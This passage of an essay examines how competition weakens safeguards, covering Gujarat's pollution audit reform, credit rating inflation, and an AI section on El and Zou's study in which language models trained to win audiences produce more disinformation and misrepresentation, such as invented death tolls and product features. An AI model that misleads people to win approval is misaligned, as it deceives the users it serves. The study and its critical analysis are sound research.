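Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They also checked the old one by sending independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. For particulates (fine solid matter in boiler smoke), auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants just within the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the engineers' measurements. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

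Prices help explain this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant would have cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. An auditor who took them all would have lost money on the job and might also have lost the client.

To prevent this, the system barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But the board rarely examined the auditors' work, and it considered their reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. The plants went to court to have the system abolished, arguing that the board never followed up on the audits, but they lost.

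### What the reform changed

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most of them made textiles. A random draw placed 233 plants under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and each plant had to accept the one it got. They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, regardless of what the auditors reported. The fee covered the full measurements and left a modest profit. The researchers had raised the money for the pool themselves, so plants didn't have to pay the higher price of an honest audit.

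Engineers from independent colleges then re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check, but not when. In the first year, auditors faced no stated penalty for a bad result. From the start of the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

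By the end of the second year, about 5% of readings falsely showed compliance under the reform, compared with 29% under the old system. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the reformed system, so the drop wasn't due to the reform attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the reform, with auditors placing 39% of plants just within the particulate limit, where the engineers found 14%.

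About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again, including at plants that had never filed an audit report. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, a borderline statistically significant result, while air pollution barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% cut in both air and water pollutants, but the journal article doesn't support that claim for air.

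The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board punished them far more often. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just above one. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

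### Which part removed the pressure

Random assignment and central payment ended auditors' competition for clients. Because plants have no say in who audits them, they can't replace their auditor, and an auditor gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. On their own, re-checks and paying for accuracy would leave that competition in place, but they make a false report riskier for the auditor.

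The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed system received the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some parts would do little alone. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can invent the readings, keep the fixed fee and take a bribe from the plant. Re-checks have to counteract auditors' incentive to be lenient if plants still choose who audits them.

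Reported pollution was already about 0.22 standard deviations higher under the reform at the start of the first year, when auditors were randomly assigned, paid a flat fee and re-checked, but not rewarded for accuracy. When the reward began at the start of 2010, reported pollution jumped by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend. The reward therefore appears to have mattered about as much as the earlier changes combined. But this comparison is over time and not randomized, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

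New York is a rough comparison. The state already had fixed fees and surprise checks, but it let car owners choose the garage, and garages still seem to have competed on leniency. This suggests that fixing the price does little if those being inspected can still choose the inspector. Random assignment might not be enough for New York, because a garage could still pass an assigned car in the hope of winning the owner's repair work. The state would therefore also need to separate testing from repairs. For complaints systems, the equivalent of Gujarat's reform would be for the city to choose the paired testers and pay them the same whatever they find, because a software firm that hired its own testers could replace them after a bad result.

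The new audit fee was 21,000 rupees ($420) higher than the average price under the old system. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost, including re-checks and the equipment that plants installed to reduce pollution, at around $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call both figures tentative, and their cost estimate leaves out part of what plants spent on cleaning up. Even if the benefits are several times the costs, they go mostly to people outside the plants. A plant that volunteered for honest audits would have faced a higher risk of penalties while its competitors continued to buy favourable reports, so it had little reason to adopt the reform alone.

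### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but any change to the audit system also needed the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants have paid a fixed fee. The board was still assigning auditors at random for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020), a notice from a firm that tracks Indian regulation.

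The version that the board approved in 2012 included the re-checks from the experiment, but 3ie found in 2019 that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. No official gave a specific reason, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted.

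A shortage of staff is plausible. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 report by India's national auditor, records that the state government abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, leaving it with 505. The number of permits the board supervised more than tripled between 2008 and 2020. According to 3ie, the state's emphasis on growth and ease of doing business encouraged industry to expand faster than the board could regulate it.

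Gujarat therefore kept the parts that stop plants from shopping for auditors, but left out the part that would catch an auditor who lies. Duflo and colleagues' reasoning implies that this leaves room for bribes. Nobody appears to have repeated their comparison of audits with independent measurements since 2015, so it is unclear how much of the gain in honesty remains. CAG looked at 26 audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19 and found air readings that didn't match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. A mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied, since pollution varies from day to day. The sample also included refineries and power stations, which are very different from the small textile plants in the experiment. But the board hadn't asked the auditors about missing data, and the public couldn't read the reports.

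Few others have copied even the parts that Gujarat kept. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the inspected party hired its inspector directly. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and AI companies usually select the outside evaluators who test their models. The pollution board of the Indian state of Odisha wrote a rule similar to Gujarat's for medium-risk plants (OSPCB, 2017). The board would choose each auditor at random and pay for the audit, and plants would pay the board a set yearly fee. 3ie reports that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also considered the model, had put any change into practice by 2019. Neither state had a court order requiring audits or an established group of auditors to assign, as Gujarat did. Their plants continued to certify their own compliance once a year.

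## Credit rating agencies after a third competitor entered

Companies that sell bonds choose and pay the credit rating agencies that rate them, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own inspectors before the reform. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business. A third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival around 2000. Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, so researchers can compare the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave where Fitch was strong with those they gave where it was weak.

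### What a rating measures and who pays for it

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to default on its debt and how much its lenders can expect to recover if it does. The scale runs from AAA down to D, and most of the letter grades are divided into steps, such as A+, A and A−. A bond rated BBB− or above counts as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative. Many pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and banks and insurers need more capital to hold lower-rated ones, so a borrower whose rating falls below BBB− loses buyers and pays more interest.

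Investors used to pay for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. In the 1970s the agencies began to charge issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, and investors now read the ratings for free. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) gives two reasons for the change. Photocopiers let investors share a manual instead of buying it, and the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made borrowers more eager to have an agency vouch for them.

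Moody's was already charging corporate issuers for ratings when S&P started doing so in 1974. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's before the change, and were similar afterwards. They rose most for weaker bonds and for issuers that were large or sold bonds often. Charging issuers may therefore raise ratings even without a new competitor, so a study of competition has to separate the two effects.

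Reputation was supposed to keep the agencies honest. A rating is worth paying for only if investors believe it, so an agency that inflates its clients' ratings risks its future income. As an invented example, suppose an agency can earn an extra $10 million by being lenient, with a 20% chance that investors notice and stop trusting it. If it expects $100 million in future profit, leniency costs it $20 million on average, so it stays strict. If a new rival cuts the expected profit to $40 million, leniency costs only $8 million on average, which is less than the $10 million it earns.

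In the game between two sellers of complaints systems, each firm bears a fixed share of the harm. Among rating agencies, a rival can reduce that share, since an agency with less future profit has less to lose when investors are hurt. But reputation may need competition to work at all, because investors who distrust the only agency have nowhere else to go. Economic theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

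Feedback on ratings is also slow. Agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature, and few of the borrowers ever default, so an agency can be too generous for years before anybody can prove it.

### Three signs of weaker ratings

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) measured competition by Fitch's share of the bond ratings that the three agencies issued in an industry each year. They used about 1.1 million ratings from 1995 to 2006. Fitch's share in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in the first half of the period to 42% in the second, but in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12% to 15%.

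They then looked only at ratings from S&P and Moody's. If competition makes agencies lenient, these two should have become more generous in industries like real estate than in industries like transport. This comparison removes anything that affected all ratings in the same year, and the researchers also adjusted for lasting differences between industries.

Ratings rose with Fitch's share. An increase of 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) went with an average rise of 0.19 steps, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and adjusted for their finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was only marginally significant. For individual bonds, it was about one in seventeen. The rise was larger among companies with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

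Ratings also became less informative about bond prices. Investors demand a higher yield (the return a bond offers at its current price) from a borrower they consider risky, so a good rating should go with a low yield. Becker and Milbourn found that this link was about a third weaker when Fitch's share of ratings in an industry in a given year was 31% (the 75th percentile) than when it was 13% (the 25th percentile).

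The third test was whether ratings predicted default within three years. Companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default as those with investment-grade ratings where Fitch's share was low, 4.7 times as likely at the median share, and only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. This is the paper's most striking result and also its most fragile, because it rests on 186 defaults. After the researchers adjusted for company finances, industry and year, the predictive power of ratings still fell by almost two-thirds between low and high competition. But when they averaged the data so that every industry counted equally in each year, it fell by only 14%.

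Unlike New York's car owners, American companies could hardly avoid a strict rating agency. S&P and Moody's both rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. A disappointed company could add a Fitch rating but could not remove the other two. Becker and Milbourn therefore think rating quality most likely fell because the agencies had less incentive to protect their reputations, not because issuers published only their best ratings.

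### Whether Fitch was the cause

Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt, and accounting figures predicted defaults about as well where Fitch's share was large as where it was small. Within an industry, Fitch tended to rate bonds that the older agencies had rated lower, which should have hidden some of the effect. When they predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share alone, they found an even larger rise in ratings, though they advise against relying on the size of that estimate.

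Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels once they controlled for unobservable differences between industries. For example, if an industry became safer in ways that company accounts didn't show, its companies would deserve better ratings, and Fitch might gain business there for related reasons. Ratings would then rise without the agencies lowering their standards.

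This seriously weakens the claim that Fitch's arrival inflated ratings. The estimated effect was already modest, and it shouldn't depend so heavily on how researchers adjust for industry. The results on yields and defaults are harder to explain this way, since a safer industry would have higher ratings but not necessarily less informative ones. But some other change in those industries could have made their borrowers harder to judge. For American corporate bonds, the evidence is consistent with a race to the bottom but doesn't establish one.

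Evidence from other markets is mixed. The 2017 review by Bae, Driss and Roberts describes two cases in which competition seems to have improved ratings, but the same researchers later found the opposite in Canada, in *Does competition affect ratings quality?* (2019). *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) studied companies in 27 developed markets, and *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) studied the ratings of 132 governments.

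| Borrowers | New competition | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had to itself | S&P set stricter standards than A.M. Best | Bae and colleagues (2017) |
| American companies | Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began to rate them | S&P's ratings became lower and more informative | Bae and colleagues (2017) |
| Canadian companies | S&P competed harder with DBRS, a small local agency | DBRS's ratings became higher and less informative | Bae and colleagues (2019) |
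| Japanese companies | A local agency gained official recognition in the United States | The large global agencies' ratings became higher | Hung and colleagues |
| Governments | Fitch gained market share | S&P's and Moody's ratings became higher | Vu and colleagues |
| Governments | DBRS gained market share | S&P's and Moody's ratings became lower | Vu and colleagues |

The Egan-Jones case is the most useful for understanding the mechanism. Investors pay Egan-Jones and want accurate ratings, so it can't win business by flattering borrowers. Its ratings also give investors something to compare S&P's with. The effect of a new competitor on a safeguard may therefore depend on who pays the competitor. The insurance case fits this explanation less well. It may matter more there that S&P was challenging a monopolist and needed to offer something different.

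The Japanese case avoids one weakness of the Fitch studies, because the local agency's recognition in 2007 followed from a change in American law, not from anything the large agencies had done to Japanese ratings. The large agencies then lost market share in Japan, and their ratings of Japanese companies rose compared with their ratings of companies elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific. But a global financial crisis began at about the same time and may have affected Japan differently from its neighbours.

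Hung and colleagues also found that S&P became stricter as its share of a region's market grew. A rise of one standard deviation in that share predicted ratings 0.64 steps lower in the United States and 1.34 steps lower in the other markets. But strict ratings aren't necessarily accurate. After adjustments for company finances and the economy, American ratings fell by 2.6 steps between 1994 and 2016, although defaults did not become more common. An agency risks its reputation more by being too generous than by being too harsh, so an agency with a secure market may be too harsh. That harshness then hurts borrowers, and companies with lower ratings than their finances predicted later carried less debt.

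The study of governments only partly supports the idea that competition reduces rating inflation. When Fitch's share of a region rose by one standard deviation, Moody's ratings rose by 1.6 steps on average and S&P's by 1 step. The increase was larger among governments that paid for their ratings. These effects are several times larger than Becker and Milbourn's estimates for companies.

DBRS's growth had the opposite effect, even though its own ratings were about 0.3 steps higher than the others'. Vu and colleagues suggest that the large agencies tightened their standards to undermine the newcomer's credibility instead of matching its leniency. An established agency can do this against a small challenger, but apparently not against a rival of comparable standing. DBRS's expansion also overlapped with the European debt crisis, when the large agencies were downgrading governments, which may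 explain part of the result.

The link between market share and government ratings weakened, especially for Moody's and S&P, after American and European regulators tightened their rules from 2010. If the new rules caused this, regulation protected standards from competition.

### How mortgage deals won top ratings

Becker and Milbourn left out the securities that did most to discredit the agencies. Before 2008, investment banks bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them and sold claims on the payments, divided into layers called tranches. When homeowners default, the lowest layer takes the first losses, and the top layer loses money only after those below it are gone. The protection from the lower layers is a form of credit enhancement, and an agency decides how large those layers must be for the top one to earn AAA.

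Each percentage point of cushion costs the arranger money. Suppose one agency demands a 25% cushion for a $1 billion pool and another demands 20%. With the second agency, the arranger can sell $800 million of AAA securities instead of $750 million. If investors accept one percentage point less interest on AAA securities than on the next layer down, the extra $50 million saves the arranger $500,000 a year, which gives it a reason to hire the more lenient agency.

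Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, described this problem in a 2007 memorandum that Patterson (2014) quotes in *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. McDaniel wrote that some parts of the market penalized quality by giving the work to whichever agency required the least credit enhancement for its highest rating. He warned that unchecked competition of this kind could endanger the whole financial system. McDaniel had an interest in blaming the market for Moody's failings, but he wrote this while Moody's was still profiting from the business.

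The arrangers had more power over the agencies than ordinary companies did. A few investment banks controlled most of the deals, brought repeat business and worked closely with the agencies on designing the securities. They could also stop an agency from publishing an unwanted rating by withholding the information it needed, because the securities, unlike listed companies, had no public accounts.

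Moody's and S&P also let arrangers use versions of their rating models, so an arranger could test a pool before asking for a rating. With this kind of openness, outsiders can check the method for errors and issuers can see why they got their ratings. But arrangers can also design pools to exploit the model's weaknesses. If a model relies on the borrowers' average credit score, for instance, an arranger can add a few excellent borrowers to offset some very weak ones. The average stays the same while the number of likely defaults rises. AI developers keep some test questions hidden to prevent similar gaming.

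The agencies did not always follow their models either. Researchers compared the proportion of each collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security that repackages other debts, that one large agency rated AAA with the proportion its own model would have allowed. Bae and colleagues' review reports that the correlation was only 0.49 and that the agency's adjustments commonly favoured the issuer. Analysts can legitimately adjust a rating for risks that a model misses. Moody's analysts also adjusted ratings of ordinary companies, but Hung and colleagues found that those adjustments became more pessimistic as Moody's gained market share. Analysts' judgement seems to have moved ratings in whichever direction suited the agency's commercial position.

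Reviewers also had too many deals to examine. In 2008, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, reported on their examination of the agencies. Posner's *SEC issues report on credit rating agencies*, a law firm's note on press coverage of the findings, describes overburdened staff, conflicts of interest and an undue focus on profit. Moody's revenue had grown from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, so it could presumably have afforded more analysts. But hiring them would have reduced profits, and slower reviews might have sent arrangers to other agencies.

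Those findings don't isolate the effect of competition, since a monopolist that depended on issuers' fees would also be tempted to rate too many deals with too few people, though it would have less reason to fear losing a deal. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations emphasised competition more, concluding in 2011 that the agencies had weakened their standards as each tried to win business with the most favourable rating. Statistical studies of these securities also find inflated ratings under competitive pressure, and in their review Bae and colleagues consider this evidence much stronger than the evidence for corporate bonds.

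In 2007, about 60% of these structured securities worldwide had AAA ratings, compared with 1% of corporate bonds. By the end of June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of the CDO tranches from 2005–2007 that it had originally rated AAA, and 80% had fallen below investment grade. Investors who had relied on the ratings bore the losses. An agency that had required a larger cushion against losses would have lost the fee years earlier, and the investors it protected would not have paid it anything.

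### What regulators changed

In 2006, when many of the failed deals were already on the market, Congress gave the SEC authority to register and oversee rating agencies. SEC staff examine the agencies and must publish their findings. The SEC (2011) announced that staff had concerns about all ten registered agencies, including apparent failures to follow their own rating methods. A year later, the SEC (2012) reported that all but one had dealt appropriately with the staff's recommendations. But ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) describes later examinations in which staff again found agencies departing from their own criteria. Outside inspection evidently led agencies to correct particular faults, but it did not prevent similar ones from recurring.

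Issuers also continued to drop strict agencies. In 2010, S&P expressed reservations about parts of a mortgage deal by the investment firm Redwood Trust. Redwood chose Moody's instead and sold more than $200 million of securities with a Moody's AAA rating. Two years later, Fitch's chief executive said Credit Suisse had dropped the agency from a deal for taking a harsher view than two rivals. These two cases can't show how common the practice was.

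Agencies now tell companies more about how to keep a rating. Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025) examined over 20,000 S&P reports from 2008 to 2020 and found that 75% of reports now disclose thresholds for financial ratios. For example, S&P might say it will consider a downgrade if a company's debt exceeds three times its annual earnings. The company can respond by borrowing less, as a lender would want, or by moving debt to where the ratio doesn't include it. S&P sets looser thresholds when it has less reason to worry about its reputation, so commercial pressure can influence even a published standard.

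Issuers were still paying S&P in January 2021. Its fees for companies and governments then ran up to 0.072% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $110,000. In 2008 it had charged companies up to 0.0425%, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rates, rating a $500 million bond cost $212,500 in 2008 and $360,000 in 2021.

Regulators in both the United States and Europe have tried to add more agencies. The number officially recognised in the United States rose from three to nine by 2020, although the three largest still issued 98.8% of ratings on outstanding government securities. A European Union rule encourages an issuer that wants more than one rating to hire at least one agency with no more than 10% of the market, and to document its decision if it doesn't. The issuer still chooses the agency, whereas Gujarat took that choice away from its factories. The agencies most likely to gain from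 such rules want regulators to go further. *Finishing What Congress Started*, by Richard Sibthorpe, an executive at Morningstar DBRS (formerly DBRS), argues that the United States still needs more competition in ratings.

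## Satisficing against rivals who maximize

A developer that satisfices, stopping work on a measure once it reaches a set level, may lose customers to a rival that keeps improving it, just as a strict rating agency could lose deals to a lenient one. How many it loses depends on what the rival gains by going further and whether that advantage grows over time.

### What a model gains by training for its audience

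In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured how language models change when training rewards them for winning over an audience. They gave three tasks to two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 8 billion parameters. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. In the elections task, it turned a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and in the social media task, it turned a news article into a post meant to attract likes. In every task, they instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

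The model wrote two versions of a message about each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each chose the version they would buy, vote for or like. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model only on the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In their second method, text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions, so it could learn which parts of a message worked.

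They then tested the models on another 1,024 items per task. The audience chose between a message from the trained model and one from the same model before training, so a 50% win rate would mean that training had made no difference. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content using a fixed question, or probe, for each kind of harm. In the table, the first win rate is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

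| Model and task | Win rate above 50% (points) | Probe | Flagged before training | Flagged after rejection fine-tuning | Flagged after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.08 / 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 6.26 / 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 2.41 / 3.04 | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Qwen, elections | 2.41 / 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
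| Llama, elections | 4.16 / 4.87 | Populism | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Llama, elections | 4.16 / 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 5.44 / 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, social media | 5.44 / 7.51 | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Llama, social media | 2.82 / 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama, social media | 2.82 / 2.43 | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

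The clearest trade-off is in Qwen's social media posts. After text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons, but the share of its posts flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Telling the model to stick to the facts was evidently a weak safeguard. One post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80, while the article said at least 78.

El and Zou count a rise in harm in nine of the ten cases in the table. The exception is Llama on social media, which won more likes while inventing fewer figures. After rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, but their win rate rose by only 0.08 points.

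The paper's abstract combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from training with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same run. El and Zou's later abstract, published with the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, has the same figures.

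Some of the numbers are small, which matters more than the mixing of runs. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou ran the probe three times on the untrained Llama's pitches, the share flagged ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider gap than that between the trained and untrained models.

The probes are also crude. The disinformation probe detects only numbers that aren't in the source, so it misses a lie told in words and flags a correct figure from elsewhere. The populism probe looks for phrases such as "fight for the people", which human candidates often use. The misrepresentation probe is closer to what most people would call harm. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone.

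El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The trained models' advantage was about the same or larger, but harm fell in 7 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and probe, compared with 2 of 20 for the first audience. On average, populism and misrepresentation still rose, disinformation in elections didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The amount of harm the training causes therefore seems to depend on the audience the model is trained to please.

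The advantage in sales also held with real people. Participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The significance test treated these choices as independent, although only 38 people made them, so it overstates how certain the result is. Participants also chose between descriptions and never received a product to compare with the pitch. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented claims.

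None of the runs stopped at a target, so the study measures how much a model that trains for its audience gains over one that doesn't train at all. A satisficer, which might stop training once it won 53% of comparisons, would fall somewhere in between. If most of the harm appears late in training, stopping there would prevent most of it while losing a modest amount of sales. If the harm appears early, the satisficer would lose sales and still mislead people. Measuring wins and harm at intervals during training would show which is true.

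One safeguard did hold in El and Zou's research. They also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. A refusal like this applies to all of a provider's customers, so no campaign can get ahead of another by using that provider. But a campaign can train an openly available model such as Qwen or Llama instead.

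### How a small edge grows

Suppose two firms start with half the market each, and in every round their shares grow or shrink in proportion to their win rates. If the leader's win rate is 57.5%, like Qwen's on social media, the ratio of its share to its rival's grows by a factor of 1.35 each round, and after ten rounds it has about 95% of the market. If the leader's win rate is 50.08%, like Qwen's in sales after rejection fine-tuning, it has about 51% after ten rounds and would need almost 700 to reach 90%.

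This assumes that winning one round brings a firm more customers in the next, perhaps because revenue pays for advertising or because a platform shows popular posts to more people. If every customer instead compares both firms again each round, the split stays at 57.5% to 42.5%. A firm that needs 30% of the market to cover its fixed costs could survive indefinitely under that split, but it would fall below 30% in the third round if earlier wins brought in more customers.

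The calculation also holds the edge constant and leaves out fines. The trailing firm could improve its messages, and customers who had bought a "silicone" case made of something else might stop believing the leader. The trailing firm here did no training for its audience, so a satisficer that did some would lose ground more slowly.

### Whether markets select maximizers

Economists have long disagreed about whether markets eliminate firms that don't maximize profits. Milton Friedman argued that natural selection supports the assumption that firms maximize, because a firm that strays too far from the most profitable course is unlikely to stay in business. On this view, a satisficing developer is unlikely to last.

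Alchian (1950) is often cited for the same argument, but he set a lower standard for survival. *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of the subject by Blume and Easley (2007), opens with the passage in which he wrote that "realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability". A market can select profitable firms even if they all act at random. Alchian also thought that "maximize profits" gives a manager no guidance under uncertainty. One plan may have a higher average return but also a greater chance of a large loss, and nobody can know beforehand which plan will earn more. According to Econlib, a website on economics, Friedman encouraged the article's publication and accepted this point about uncertainty, but readers came to interpret Alchian through Friedman's methodological argument.

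A satisficer survives by Alchian's standard as long as it covers its costs. It has to maximize only when competition is so fierce that anything less would lose money. Competition among New York's emissions garages doesn't seem to have been that fierce, since the strictest garages were scarcer near rivals but hadn't disappeared.

Sidney Winter, another economist, objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists and spreads. If a firm stumbles on the most profitable course by luck, other firms have no method to copy. Winter also argued that selection is weak where competition is weak. But he and Richard Nelson later described a case in which maximizers win. If prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology, and each firm grows by reinvesting its profits, then the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. This case resembles the market in which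 a 7.5-point edge turns into a 95% share.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, an entrepreneur raises money for a risky business by promising investors dividends that depend on its earnings. Maximizing profit means maximizing the total expected dividends, with later dividends counting for less. An entrepreneur who does this is certain to fail eventually. Many other policies also attract investors and give the firm some chance of surviving forever. If new firms are varied enough, practically all the firms left after a long time will be ones that did not maximize profit.

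An invented example shows how maximizing can ruin a firm. A firm has a 60% chance of earning $1 million each year and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. It starts with $3 million in reserve and fails when the reserve runs out. Its owners prefer money now to money later, so once the reserve is large enough, they would rather take out the next dollar than leave it as protection. If they take out everything above $3 million, three losing years in a row will ruin the firm, and that will eventually happen. If they took out nothing, the firm would have a 70% chance of surviving forever, but no investor would finance a firm that never paid a dividend. A firm that pays out half its average profit can attract investors, and its reserve still tends to grow, so it may never fail.

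This helps a satisficing developer less than it might seem to. The survivors in the example limit what they pay their owners, which a firm can do without making its advertisements any less misleading. A reserve lets a firm keep a safeguard through some bad years, but only if the firm expects to make a profit on average. Suppose a rival's more persuasive product turned the firm's average profit of $200,000 a year into an average loss of $100,000 a year. A reserve of $3 million would last about 30 years on average, and no reserve would last forever. The firms in Dutta and Radner's model also compete for investors' money, while the danger for a satisficer is losing customers to its rival.

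Firms that don't maximize profits aren't necessarily gentler. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that where firms have market power, a "spiteful" firm can outlast profit maximizers by giving up some of its own profit to reduce theirs by more. For example, a seller of complaints systems might cut its prices and lose $1 million if this cost its rival $3 million.

### Whether a careful developer can copy its rivals

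A developer with good aims might avoid the problem by doing everything its rivals do to win, then using its gains for better ends. This idea, known as the strategy-stealing assumption, comes from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined it in "Can goodness compete?", a 2025 talk about the very long-term future. He imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually use them, so the utilitarian is at no disadvantage.

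Carlsmith distinguishes failures of this assumption from negative-sum competition, such as an arms race or the race to the bottom between two sellers of complaints systems. He is optimistic that competitors can avoid many such races by coordinating, perhaps with better technology, since everyone would gain from an agreement. He thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate the two problems clearly enough.

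Agreements don't help against a competitor that wants the destructive outcome for its own sake. Carlsmith's main example is "locust-like" agents, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and they would have no reason to accept an offer to slow down. Even the paperclip maker wouldn't copy that strategy, because burning the galaxy would destroy the material for its paperclips.

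He lists several less exotic ways copying can fail. A good agent may refuse to lie or steal, or the winning strategy may itself cause suffering. People may be easier to persuade of some values than of others. Agents that reflect less may make mistakes by their own standards and still have an advantage over more cautious ones.

Satisficing is one of these exceptions because it restricts how a developer competes as well as what it does with what it gains. A satisficer couldn't copy a maximizer completely and remain a satisficer, but it could copy much of what the maximizer does, and El and Zou's results allow a rough estimate of how much.

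After text feedback, the probe flagged 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts for invented figures. An honest competitor could publish the same posts but replace the flagged ones with accurate versions. The two would tie on the other 95% of posts. Even if every flagged post beat its replacement, the honest competitor's win rate would be only 2.4 points below 50%, while the untrained model's was 7.5 points below. If market shares grew as in the earlier calculation, the honest competitor would have 28% of the market after ten rounds, compared with 5% for the untrained model.

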